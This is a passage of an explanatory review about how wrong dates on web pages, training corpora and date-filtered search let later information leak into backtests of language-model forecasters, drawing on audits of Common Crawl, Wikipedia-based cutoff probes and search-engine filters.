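# Misdated web text as a threat to language model forecasting evaluations

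## How web text gets its date, and why forecasting tests depend on it

A large language model learns to predict how a passage continues by training on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Researchers also use such models as forecasters, asking them for the probability of an event such as another country joining NATO before 2024. The cleanest way to grade a forecast is to ask for it before the outcome is known, wait, and compare it with what happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard but explain that researchers usually use other methods because the wait can last months or years, and a developer who wants to know whether a new model beats the last one needs the answer now.

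In a *backtest*, researchers give a forecaster questions whose answers are already known, but allow it to use only what people knew by an earlier date, called the *as-of date*. Any later information that enters the forecast is *temporal leakage*.

Backtesting is an old practice in finance, where it works well because a trading rule contains no knowledge of later events. *Backtesting with LLMs*, an explainer from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gives the example of a rule that companies worth less than ten times last year's earnings are underpriced. Anyone can run that rule over old prices, but human traders can't be tested this way because they can't forget events such as Brexit. A language model is more like the trader, since its knowledge of the world is part of it and no instruction reliably switches that knowledge off. A model can be backtested only because its training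 stops at some point, leaving it without knowledge of later events. In FutureSearch's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not name the winner of the November 2025 New York mayoral election with web access off, so it could still make a forecast. With web access on, the first article it opened about the leading candidate would have revealed the answer.

Evaluators often grade these forecasts with the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The evaluator averages this over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not. The penalties are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for a score of 0.065. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that answering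 50% to every question scores 0.25. If the forecaster in the example finds a page that reveals the second answer and lowers the 30% to 2%, that penalty drops to 0.0004 and the average to about 0.02, an improvement of more than two thirds with no gain in forecasting skill.

### Two ways in for later knowledge

Later knowledge can enter through the training text. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe how this happens when a model's training cutoff falls after the as-of date. Articles written between the two dates can cover the events that settle a question, and a model trained on those articles can pick up the answer even if the question itself never appeared in its training data. Their example is whether some country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. A model whose training data run past the outcome may recall it, while one whose data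 stop earlier has to reason.

Later information can also come in through documents that the forecaster retrieves during the test. Serious forecasting systems read a lot before making a forecast, so evaluators have to let them search, usually restricting the search to pages dated before the as-of date. El Lahib and colleagues examined the usual tool for this, the date filter of an ordinary search engine, and found that Google's filter let major later information through for 71% of their questions.

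Both protections rely on a date. For retrieval, it is the date attached to each page. For training, it is the *stated cutoff*, the date a developer gives as the end of a model's training data, though developers do not all mean the same thing by it. In 2025 Anthropic's *Models overview* listed two dates for each model: a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff", the end of the data as a whole. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 these were January and July 2025. An evaluator who used the January date would have counted six months of events as unseen, although the model had trained on text from those months. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users where answers become unreliable, not to separate training data from test data. The relevant date for a backtest is the *effective cutoff*, the date up to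 which a model shows knowledge of a given source or topic when tested, and this can differ from the stated cutoff.

### The four dates of a page

A web page can carry four different dates, and much of the confusion about leakage comes from treating them as one.

- The *publication date* is the date the page gives for its first appearance.
- The *modification date* is the date that the page, or the server delivering it, gives for its last change.
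- The *capture date* is the day on which an archive or a crawler (a program that fetches pages in bulk) made a copy.
- The *content date* is the date of the latest event or fact that the text reflects.

Publishers supply the publication and modification dates of their pages. In its guidance, Google asks site owners to show a date on the page and to fill in two fields in the page's code, datePublished and dateModified. Google then combines several signals to estimate a "byline date", when the page was published or updated, because "all factors can be prone to issues". A person who filters by this date cannot tell whether it refers to publication or an update.

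The collector, rather than the publisher, records the capture date. The content date has no field. Google even tells site owners to keep the dates of the events they describe out of the date fields. This is sensible for a newspaper, but it means that somebody has to work out the content date by reading, which can be hard. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, with an as-of date in October 2021, El Lahib and colleagues retrieved a CNN timeline of the conflict running from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentions no war, so a reader can infer the answer even though no sentence states it.

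The content date cannot be later than the capture date, because a copy cannot contain text that had not yet been written. Publication and modification dates have no guaranteed order relative to these two dates or to each other.

### How text comes to be misdated

*Misdated text* here means text whose assigned date is earlier than its content date. The simplest cause is a false label. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the search to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the prize. El Lahib and colleagues found a page marked as last updated in 2020 that reports Finland joining NATO in 2023. An evaluator who checked each search result against the date on its page would still accept this page. Some false labels are defaults, as when publishing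 software fills an empty date field with 1 January 1970, the zero point of many computer clocks.

Perhaps more often, a page's date is correct for its original publication but wrong for text added later. One question in El Lahib and colleagues' audit asked, as of 11 November 2021, whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The date-filtered search returned a missile-tracking database first published in 2017, which its editors had updated with launches through 2023.

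The same question also brought up a 2016 article whose body contained no later information, but a box of related articles beside it included a snippet reporting a launch in December 2023. Comments and advertisements can also add newer information to an old page. A person would probably skip the box, but software that extracts the page's text may pass all of it to the model.

Old documents can also contain later text, which matters for *date-limited models*, which researchers train from scratch only on text dated before a chosen day. In *Introducing talkie*, a post about a model trained on English text from before 1931, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) write that leakage can come from modern documents with faulty dates and from old documents with introductions or footnotes added later. They also report that modern AI systems for transcribing scans tend to insert modern facts into the transcript,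 so even a correctly dated book can contain later content by the time it enters the corpus. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports having to remove library ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donor notes and web addresses. Most of that material wouldn't help a model forecast events, but an editor's preface written fifty years after the book could reveal what happened in between.

Dates in library catalogues can also be unreliable. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of pre-1918 Polish text selected by the publication dates in source catalogues, and calls those dates unreliable. For classical Chinese, *Lüshi-1840* (2026) concludes that metadata cannot supply a cutoff. The cutoff had to be constructed book by book, and some later material still remained.

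A filter admits a page when its date label falls on or before the as-of date. A label that is too early can let in text from after that date, while one that is too late can exclude a page the forecaster could fairly have used. Losing a page seldom matters much, because other pages usually carry the same news, but a single leaked page can reveal the answer to a forecasting question. The two kinds of error therefore don't cancel out, and a corpus whose dates are right on average can still leak badly.

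Discarding text can bias the score, though. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an article that suggested the wrong outcome before its editors updated it. A forecaster working at the time would have read the misleading version. If an evaluator discards the article because of the update, the model never sees that version, and its score comes out a little too high.

### What a frozen corpus rules out

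Wrong dates on web pages do not mean that a model knows about events after its cutoff. Suppose a developer finishes collecting text on day T and adds nothing afterwards. Every document in the collection existed by T, so none can report an event from after T, though some may contain predictions of one. This is true whatever dates the documents carry. A page from 2019 may be dated 1970 and a page from 2023 may be dated 2031, but both still come from before T. A model trained only on that collection, and tested without retrieval on events after T, has no leaked answers to recall. Zhang and Stadie make this an assumption in their mathematics, writing that "the future cannot leak" for a model with no retrieval tools and no fine-tuning on later data.

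The same reasoning applies to documents retrieved during a test. A *frozen archive* is a collection of documents that does not change after capture and that a forecaster can search as of a past date. FutureSearch builds one by saving 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question when the question is asked, and its forecasting agents can then search only the saved copies. Those copies cannot contain information from after the capture, but the tool that ranks them may reflect later knowledge of what turned out to matter. The archive also does not help if the evaluator picks an as-of date earlier than the capture.

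Wrong date labels become dangerous when someone captures text late and then selects from it by a claimed earlier date. Every date-filtered search of the live web does this, as does anyone who builds a date-limited model from today's scans and web crawls. In both cases, only the label keeps later information from the forecaster, unless a further check backs it up.

A freeze can also fail without any bad labels, because training has several stages. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text, then train it further on conversations, human preferences and other material that they may have gathered later. A stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the official template has a field for the latest date of collection. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training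 Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its Apertus 1.5 models, gives a cutoff of 28 April 2026 for the pretraining dataset but no date for the later stages.

A model's stated cutoff may be earlier than the last capture of web text in its training data. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company's crawler collected data until about May, and gives 6 August as the latest date for any training data, four weeks before the model's EU release. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists May 2026 as both the reliable cutoff and the training-data cutoff, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports crawling and other collection up to July, the month of release.

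These gaps do not prove that the answers to forecasting questions leaked into training. The summaries do not give the amount of late data or its subject, and a set of mathematics problems written in August would not reveal an election result. But an evaluator who treats 1 May 2026 as the first clean day for GPT-6 Astra assumes something OpenAI has not promised. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the release date as a strict upper bound on the model's knowledge. This bound holds as long as the developer does not later add news to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. However, for GPT-6 Astra it leaves only events from September 2026 onwards, which brings back much of the waiting that backtests were meant to avoid.

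### One page under several filters

Suppose a profile of a candidate for governor is published online in March 2023. In November 2024, an editor adds a sentence saying that she won the election, without changing the publication date. A crawler copies the page in December 2024. An evaluator then asks a model, with an as-of date of June 2024, whether she will win. Each filter below keeps a page only if the date it checks is June 2024 or earlier.

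| Date the filter compares | Value for this page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | March 2023 | Admits the page, and the answer leaks |
| Modification date, if the site updated it | November 2024 | Rejects the page |
| Modification date, if the site never updated it | March 2023 | Admits the page, and the answer leaks |
| A search engine's single estimated date | March 2023 or November 2024 | Depends on the estimate |
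| Capture date | December 2024 | Rejects the page |
| Content date | November 2024 | Rejects the page, if somebody notices the added sentence |

Only the capture-date filter works without an honest publisher or an attentive reader. However, it also discards the original profile from March 2023, which the forecaster was entitled to see. A copy archived in May 2024 would solve this problem, because it would pass the filter and would not contain the added sentence.

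The damage also depends on the as-of date. The publication-date filter leaks the election result for any as-of date from March 2023 until the election. It excludes the page for an as-of date in January 2023, and admits it harmlessly for one in January 2025, when the winner was already known.

The same page can also leak later information into training data. Suppose a developer takes the December 2024 crawl, keeps the pages with publication dates up to June 2024, and announces a June 2024 cutoff. The page passes this filter because its publication date is March 2023, so the model trains on the election result. If a second developer crawled the site in June 2024 and then stopped, that corpus would contain a page with the same address and publication date but no election result.

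## What inspections of training corpora show about wrong dates

Most of the public web text that developers train on comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages in bulk since 2008. In the working notes *LURID3*, Thompson (2024) reports that Common Crawl holds more than 65 crawls and over 100 billion pages. A systematic error in its dates would affect a large share of language models.

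Common Crawl stores each crawl as thousands of WARC files, in which every record has a WARC-Date field. For a page record, this field gives the time the crawler fetched the page, so the text cannot be newer than that. The date field in FineWeb, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl, holds this same fetch time, not a publication date.

Common Crawl's files carry other dates that a careless user can mistake for the date a page was fetched. In *Warc start and end dates*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, Lund (2016) asked how to find the period a file covers. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, warned against using the timestamp in the file's name, which records when Common Crawl drew up that batch of addresses. The crawler may fetch the pages up to nine days later, so anyone who dates pages by file name dates some of them too early, which can leak later information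 into a forecasting evaluation. The dates in a file's opening records are too late. In Lund's example, they give 2 and 3 October 2016, when Common Crawl wrote the file, for pages fetched on 24 September.

Crawl names can also mislead about dates. Nagel explained that the number in a name such as CC-MAIN-2021-43 is the week in which the crawl finished, so the text does not all come from that week. Skeptric's blog post *Common Crawl Time Ranges* estimates the real periods from the earliest and latest captures of English Wikipedia in each index. The crawl named 2021-43 ran from 15 to 28 October, as Nagel's rule predicts, but the rule often fails before mid-2014. The worst case is CC-MAIN-2014-23, whose name indicates June although the crawl ran from 9 July to 2 August. A developer who used crawl names to cut off a corpus at the end of June 2014 would let in a month of later news. For the later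 crawls, Skeptric found overruns of only a few days.

### Records from 2018 stamped 2009

While tabulating the date ranges of his crawls, Thompson found that "the WARC timestamp is sometimes bogus". Two records in the August 2018 crawl carried the date 1 February 2009, and one in the August 2019 crawl carried 23 October 2018. An error like the first would be especially harmful on page text, because 2018 news labelled 2009 would pass almost any date filter.

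But all the records Thompson shows are copies of robots.txt, the small file that tells crawlers which pages of a website they may fetch. Common Crawl has published these files since August 2016, in folders separate from the page captures. Common Crawl's *November 2019 crawl archive now available* (2019) explains that the capture time for robots.txt came from the "Date" line that a website's server sends with its reply, so a server with a wrong clock could produce a wrong capture time. Common Crawl fixed the bug with that release. Its official list of known faults, *Errata*, limits the problem to robots.txt in crawls from August 2016 to November 2019, a range that includes both of his examples. It lists no fetch-time error for page text.

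A list of known faults can't rule out unknown ones, but Thompson's notes also contain a better check, which he made for another purpose. He extracted every distinct timestamp from the full index of the July 2016 crawl and found 679,686, ranging from 23 to 31 July. A 2015 crawl had 698,128, ranging from 27 August to 5 September. Both crawls predate the separate robots.txt folders, so these are the timestamps of page captures, and in each crawl they all fall within about nine days. Two crawls are a small part of the archive, but a fault like the one in 2018 would have been obvious in either.

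Common Crawl's files also seem to stay unchanged. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that the organisation said its logs show no change to any content file since 2016. Common Crawl said this in a dispute with publishers who wanted material removed, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little it had deleted.

The capture dates for page text appear accurate to within days. If wrong dates are letting later knowledge into training data, the errors are probably in the labels that people add after capture.

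### Old text in new crawls

A correct capture date does not show how old the text was when the crawler found it. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" to deal with this. It defines the term as the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely, which is narrower than this subject usually needs.

Their test uses *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If a text has N tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives each one the probability pᵢ after reading those before it, then

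perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ ).

A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity is usually lower on text the model was trained on, especially text repeated many times in the training data.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores for each month, and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's monthly averages to between 0 and 1, since raw perplexities are not comparable between models. The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Because the articles are the same every month, a dip must come from the wording of that month's versions, not from a change of subject.

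A second set contains 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. Newspapers keep adding articles and rarely rewrite old ones, so in this set perplexity should rise on articles published after a model's training data end. For the models whose web data stopped in early 2020, perplexity rose at that point, as expected.

The Wikipedia results varied much more. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J all trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and all three had their minimum in that month. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy, but its minimum fell in mid-2019. FalconRW trained on web pages collected up to February 2023, from which its developers had removed everything on Wikipedia's own domain. It still had a clear minimum, around January 2020, because the filter missed copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites.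 Model size made little difference within the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the estimates remained reliable with as few as 100 articles.

To find out why, the researchers indexed nearly four trillion tokens of training text. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten closest documents in a corpus and counted how many characters differed between each document and every monthly version of the article. If a document differed from some version by no more than 20%, they assigned it to the month of the closest version. In RedPajama, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023, even though the corpus included the March 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

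One cause was failed deduplication. Developers try to remove repeated documents, but their tools miss copies with tiny differences. FalconRW held two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers, and C4, another filtered crawl, held two of the article on Natalie Portman that differed only in spacing. Even exact copies remained in RedPajama, where the article on Adam Sandler appeared ten times. Duplication had the opposite effect in the Pile. Its makers deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, which produced the sharp minimum. In a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, the minimum became blurred and moved earlier.

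The other cause was that much of the text on the web is old. A crawl from 2023 contains many old versions of Wikipedia articles, going back to 2016, presumably because the sites that copied the articles never updated their copies. A new crawl therefore adds a lot of old text to a corpus along with some new text.

Both causes mostly make models' knowledge older than their stated cutoffs suggest, which is the opposite of leakage. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), a post by Ai2, the institute that makes the open OLMo models, explains that ordinary users may therefore get outdated facts presented as current ones.

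A model whose effective cutoff tests as mid-2019 may still have read about events from 2020, so an evaluator cannot safely treat those events as unseen. The minimum of the curve shows where most of the matching text lies, not where the text stops. RedPajama's training data ran into 2023, so a backtest on 2020 events would have used questions whose answers the model could have read. A few documents can reveal an election result while barely moving the curve.

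### Later uses of the method

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied the perplexity test to five newer models and combined the results with eight of the original ones. All thirteen estimates were earlier than the training data cutoff, by 2.71 years on average. The test was only six months out for the models built on the Pile, but three to five years out for the others.

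They also tried a much simpler probe, giving a model the words "In 1960 there", then the same phrase with other years, and checking whether it predicted a past-tense verb next. The estimate is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together become more likely than "was" and "were". Across the thirteen models, the estimate was off by about ten months on average.

| Model | Training data end | Perplexity estimate | Verb-tense estimate |
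|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Eight months of the roughly five-year perplexity error were unavoidable, because the original set of Wikipedia versions stops in April 2023 and can't match a December cutoff. The rest fits the explanation Cheng and colleagues gave, since newer models rely more heavily on web crawls full of old copies.

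The verb-tense probe is closer, but it doesn't set a limit either. For most of the models in the table, it gives a year that falls before the end of the data, but when van Adrichem and colleagues used the probe to estimate a month as well as a year, it gave January 2029 for the larger OLMo 2 model. *DatedGPT* (2026) instead uses the perplexity curve to check a model built to know nothing after 2017, plotting the curve over company headlines from 2013 to 2024.

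Neither probe can prove much about a model whose training data is not public. Cheng and colleagues ran their probe on three such models and found much earlier Wikipedia cutoffs for Mistral and LLaMA 2, and a cutoff of roughly 2021 for Google's Gemma. They put these results in an appendix because they could not confirm them.

### An audit of central bank documents

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives exact counts of dating errors in a small collection of central bank documents. The paper tests how far language models that read such documents rely on memory of what happened next, and these tests also bear on how leaks inflate scores. The collection contains 221 statements and 208 sets of minutes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, published between February 2000 and January 2026.

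The committee publishes a statement when it announces a decision, but since 2005 it has published the minutes about three weeks after the meeting. If a copy of the minutes is dated too early, a forecaster can see a discussion that nobody outside the Federal Reserve could yet read. The researchers found 28 such files in their raw data. Each was a copy of minutes stored under the date of a conference call held between meetings, 3 to 66 days before the minutes were published. If uncorrected, these files would have put unreleased text into two of the study's 150 test forecasts and 13 entries of the data used to fit its forecasting model.

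Eight statements (3.6%) were dated one day before their release. This error matters because a forecaster predicting the decision the day before its announcement would already have it. Twenty-four sets of minutes, from 2004 to 2006, were missing from the collection because of irregular file names. In 26 statements, the extracted text continued into the web page's navigation menu. That is harmless in this case, but the same kind of extraction fault can add a box of recent headlines to the text of an old article.

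These errors were in the researchers' own files, not in any model's training data, so the counts can't be used to estimate the rate in a web corpus. They are useful because the researchers found them by comparing each file against the Federal Reserve's index, which lists every document with its release date. Few sources are this orderly, yet the files still needed four rounds of correction, and most web pages have no such index to check against.

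The same study also searched a real training corpus, the first and larger part of OLMo 2's pretraining data, which has a public index that can be searched for any exact string of words. Arunkumar and colleagues took up to three 14-word passages from each committee document, using only passages that had not appeared in an earlier one, because the statements repeat whole sentences from one meeting to the next. They found at least one such passage in 416 documents. The index contained passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none released in 2023 or later. The latest document with a match was the statement of 2 November 2022, more than a year before the December 2023 cutoff given in the model card, the developer's summary of the model.

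For this source, too, the model's training data appears to end earlier than its stated cutoff, but the gap is weak evidence for several reasons. A missing passage may be in the corpus in a slightly different form, and a match may come from a newspaper quoting the statement. Coverage was also patchy in earlier years. Up to 2022, the search found 183 of 189 statements but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes. Most importantly, the search did not cover OLMo 2's second stage of pretraining, which used a smaller, selected mix of data. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and verb tenses in samples from both stages and found that the text implied a "current year" of 2020 or earlier in the first stage and 2023 or 2024 in the second. The second-stage data could well include Fed statements from 2023.

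The index also let the researchers test a common substitute for inspecting a corpus. *Membership inference* uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether it was trained on a given text. One popular score, Min-K%, averages the probabilities of the least expected fifth of the tokens. Over all documents it seemed to work fairly well, but among documents of the same type and year it hardly separated those in the corpus from the rest, with a result of 0.54 where 0.5 is chance. The score had been reflecting the committee's changing style and the difference between statements and minutes, which are a poor basis for deciding what a model had been trained on by a certain date.

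### The missing base rate

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share of misdated documents in a large pretraining corpus. An easy partial check would be to compare each page's publication date with its capture date, which requires a collection that stores both. *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) describes such a collection for news. Klimin used pages from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to rebuild about 17 days of records that a global news database had lost in an outage in June 2025. For 281,620 articles, he took the publication date from the page and stored the archive's capture time separately.

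If a page's capture time is earlier than its recorded publication time, at least one of the two is wrong. The capture time usually seems to be right, in which case the publication label is too late, and a late label does not cause leakage. Comparing the two times cannot detect a label that is too early, because a 2025 article labelled 2019 and captured in 2025 looks like an old article that a crawler revisited. The number of mismatches would therefore give some indication of how careless publishers are with dates, but it could not be used as a leakage rate.

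*Lüshi-1840*, which covers classical Chinese books rather than web text, came closer to a full count by re-dating its candidate books. Of 14,934 books, it rejected 164, or 1.1%, as composed after the 1840 cutoff and another 245 as modern critical editions. It could not determine a date for 825 books, five times the number it rejected as late. It then searched the finished corpus for signs of later text that its cleaning rules had not used, and found more later text, including four whole books. It gives no final error rate because the books checked by hand had been chosen as risky.

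Anyone auditing a web corpus would first have to specify which date they are checking. Almost no Common Crawl pages will be misdated in the relevant sense if a developer sorts them by fetch time, but the share could be much higher if the developer uses the publication dates in the pages' code. Finding that share requires inspecting the pages, and an error rate measured for one labelling rule does not apply to another.

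Many pages in an audit would have no date to check. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) proposes paying publishers whose articles AI systems draw on, which requires knowing who published a story first. Of its 7,553 web addresses, 966 had no publication time, and another 3,043 had a time of exactly midnight, which suggests that the publisher gave only the day. Undated pages need their own category, because dropping them would limit the audit to the better-maintained part of the web.

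The sample also has to be random within groups. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) uses a small but workable design, with five documents drawn at random for each combination of ten sources and four years, 200 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read them and flagged 19 for suspicious dates. A flag only marks a document for checking, so the 9.5% flagged is not an error rate. The same model also marked two documents from 2026 as anomalous for mentioning a "Department of War", because it believed no such department existed. An automatic checker with outdated knowledge will wrongly flag the recent material that the audit is meant to find, so people would have to confirm the flags.

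For a web corpus, an auditor would group pages by type of site, crawl and claimed year, and sample from each group. Older claimed years deserve extra sampling because there has been more time for edits. A page dated 2012 but captured in 2024 could have been changed at any point in those twelve years. The auditor should read the extracted text that the model receives, rather than the page as it looks in a browser, and should count copies, since a model is more likely to memorize a leaked article that appears ten times.

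A small random sample can show that a corpus contains misdated documents, but showing that they are rare takes a much larger sample. If 10 of 1,000 sampled documents are misdated, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. If none of n sampled documents is misdated, the 95% upper limit on the true share is about 3/n, so an auditor would need to check 30,000 documents and find no errors to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. In a corpus of a billion documents, that rate would still allow 100,000 misdated ones.

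For a forecasting test, the more useful number is the share of questions that some misdated document answers. An auditor could measure this by starting from events instead of documents. The passages that Arunkumar and colleagues searched for would work well for this, because each first became public on a known day. If one of them appears in a document labeled with an earlier date, the label is almost certainly wrong, and the auditor has found the error without reading a random sample. The method needs a corpus that outsiders can search, with its date labels intact, and it would miss leaks that word the news differently.

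## What audits of date-restricted search show, and the frozen archives built in response

Researchers have counted misdated documents in search engine results, but nobody has done so for a large training corpus. El Lahib and colleagues audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo because most backtests had relied on similar filters or on the dates that pages report. One of the systems they list comes from the 2024 report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*.

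### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

The audit started from 393 resolved questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, with outcomes between 2021 and 2025. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries. The researchers ran the queries with each search engine's date filter, using the day the question opened as the as-of date, and collected about 100 pages per question. Google supplied 38,879 pages. DuckDuckGo supplied 34,454, with usable results for 389 of the questions.

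OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then scored every page from 0 to 4 for how much it revealed about the answer. The model also had the true answer to each question, which helps a judge detect hints but may also lead it to find hints in neutral text. The table gives the share of questions with at least one page at or above each score.

| Score | What the page contains | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
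| 0 | No later information, or none relevant to the question | – | – |
| 1 | Later information on the topic that would not change a forecast | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The scoring instructions illustrate the scale with a question about whether two countries will ratify a treaty by 2024. News that one of them joined a related initiative in 2023 scores 2, and news that its parliament introduced a ratification bill scores 3. A page that reveals the answer only by omission can score at most 3.

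About a third of all pages contained some later information (33.2% for Google and 34.5% for DuckDuckGo). These figures are not leakage rates and may include many harmless pages, because the instructions give a "Copyright 2024" line as an example of later information that should score 0.

Two people also scored 134 of the pages. The model's score matched theirs 76.1% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. Agreement was 0.85 on a measure that gives large disagreements more weight, where 1 is perfect. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 134 pages to check their instructions while revising them.

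A bigger concern is that one wrong score among 100 pages is enough to make a question count as leaked. If the model mistakenly gave a 4 to one clean page in 500, about 18% of questions would count as leaked even if none were. A sample of 134 pages is too small to rule out an error rate that low. The 41% and 55% could therefore be somewhat too high, but they're unlikely to be mostly error, because the pages the model flagged were very useful for forecasting.

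### What the leaked pages did to forecasts

To measure the effect on forecasting scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b pages from the Google audit and asked it to forecast 93 yes-or-no questions. The questions all opened in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and each had at least one page with a score of 4.

| Pages the model received | Average number | Mean Brier score | Median |
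|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

More than 70 clean pages hardly improved the model's forecasts, while about five leaky pages improved its Brier score from 0.242 to 0.108. The median scores correspond to assigning the correct outcome a probability of about 68% with clean pages and 88% with leaky ones.

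The mean is much worse than the median because the model was badly wrong on a minority of questions, even with a page that supposedly revealed the answer. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that one misleading passage can mislead a model that has only two or three pages. Some of those pages may also have received the wrong score. The instructions could have contributed too. They included a statement that the conditions for a "yes" had not yet been met, which gave the forecaster a reason to distrust a page reporting that they had.

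The drop of 0.134 does not apply to backtests in general. The researchers chose these questions because a page revealed the answer, and 59% of the questions in the Google audit had no such page. In the leaky conditions the model also read only leaky pages, whereas a forecaster using the search engine would have found them among dozens of clean ones. The same model did both the scoring and the forecasting, so it would tend to read, or misread, a page the same way both times.

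### How the pages passed the filter

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways later information can get into date-filtered search results: wrong timestamps, updates to old pages, boxes of related articles, and omissions that hint at later events. They give one example of each but don't report what share of the leaks each causes, so the audit shows how often date-filtered search leaks but not how often a wrong date is the cause.

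The shares would be hard to work out because the categories overlap. An omission explains how a reader could infer the answer from a page, but not how the page passed the filter. The CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran has "2025/06" in its web address, yet the search returned it for an as-of date in October 2021. The search engine had apparently dated the page more than three years too early, so it also belongs in the wrong-timestamp category.

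The example of a wrong timestamp is ambiguous as well. The page that mentioned Finland joining NATO, despite a last-updated date in 2020, was the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker of candidates in the 2020 US election. News about Finland would be out of place in the tracker itself, so the text may have come from a box of recent articles, and the tracker's date could be correct.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Better text extraction would remove the boxes with little effort, but fixing an updated article requires an older copy, and correcting a false date requires independent evidence of when the page appeared. Without knowing each cause's share, nobody can say how much of the 71% better text extraction would eliminate.

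Leakage was lower for more recent as-of dates. Among questions with an as-of date in 2021, 46% of Google's pages and 47% of DuckDuckGo's contained later information. The figures were 47% and 48% for 2022, 35% and 31% for 2023, and 27% and 28% for 2025. The sample had no questions from 2024. El Lahib and colleagues attribute the trend to older pages having had more time to be updated. Wrong timestamps would produce the same trend, though, because the earlier the as-of date, the more later pages there are for a search engine to misdate. Choosing recent questions reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, since more than a quarter of the pages contained later information even for 2025.

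### Ranking with hindsight

A search can also leak later information even when every page it returns is old and unedited, because the search engine's choice of pages may reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results. Wuhan is a large city, and the institute became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. They also searched for "jan 6" before 2020. The top result was misdated, like the Nobel Peace Prize page they had found dated nine months before the award. The second was an article on how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless one knows about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

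The likely explanation is that Google ranks old pages with its current algorithm, which reflects what people have searched for and linked to since. Paleka and colleagues present this as a strong hypothesis. They could not prove it because they had no record of what the same search would have returned in 2018, when a major research institute might have ranked well anyway.

El Lahib and colleagues' audit could not have caught this kind of leak, because their judge read one page at a time and each page about the virology institute would have scored 0. The leak comes from which pages the search returns and how it ranks them. A forecaster asked in 2018 about the risks facing Wuhan would learn something from seeing a virus laboratory near the top of the results.

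Discarding suspicious pages can't fix the ranking either. Paleka and colleagues propose using a simpler method that ranks pages by how often they contain the query's words, or using a ranking model from before the as-of date, but warn that either option might return much worse results.

### Archives captured when the question is asked

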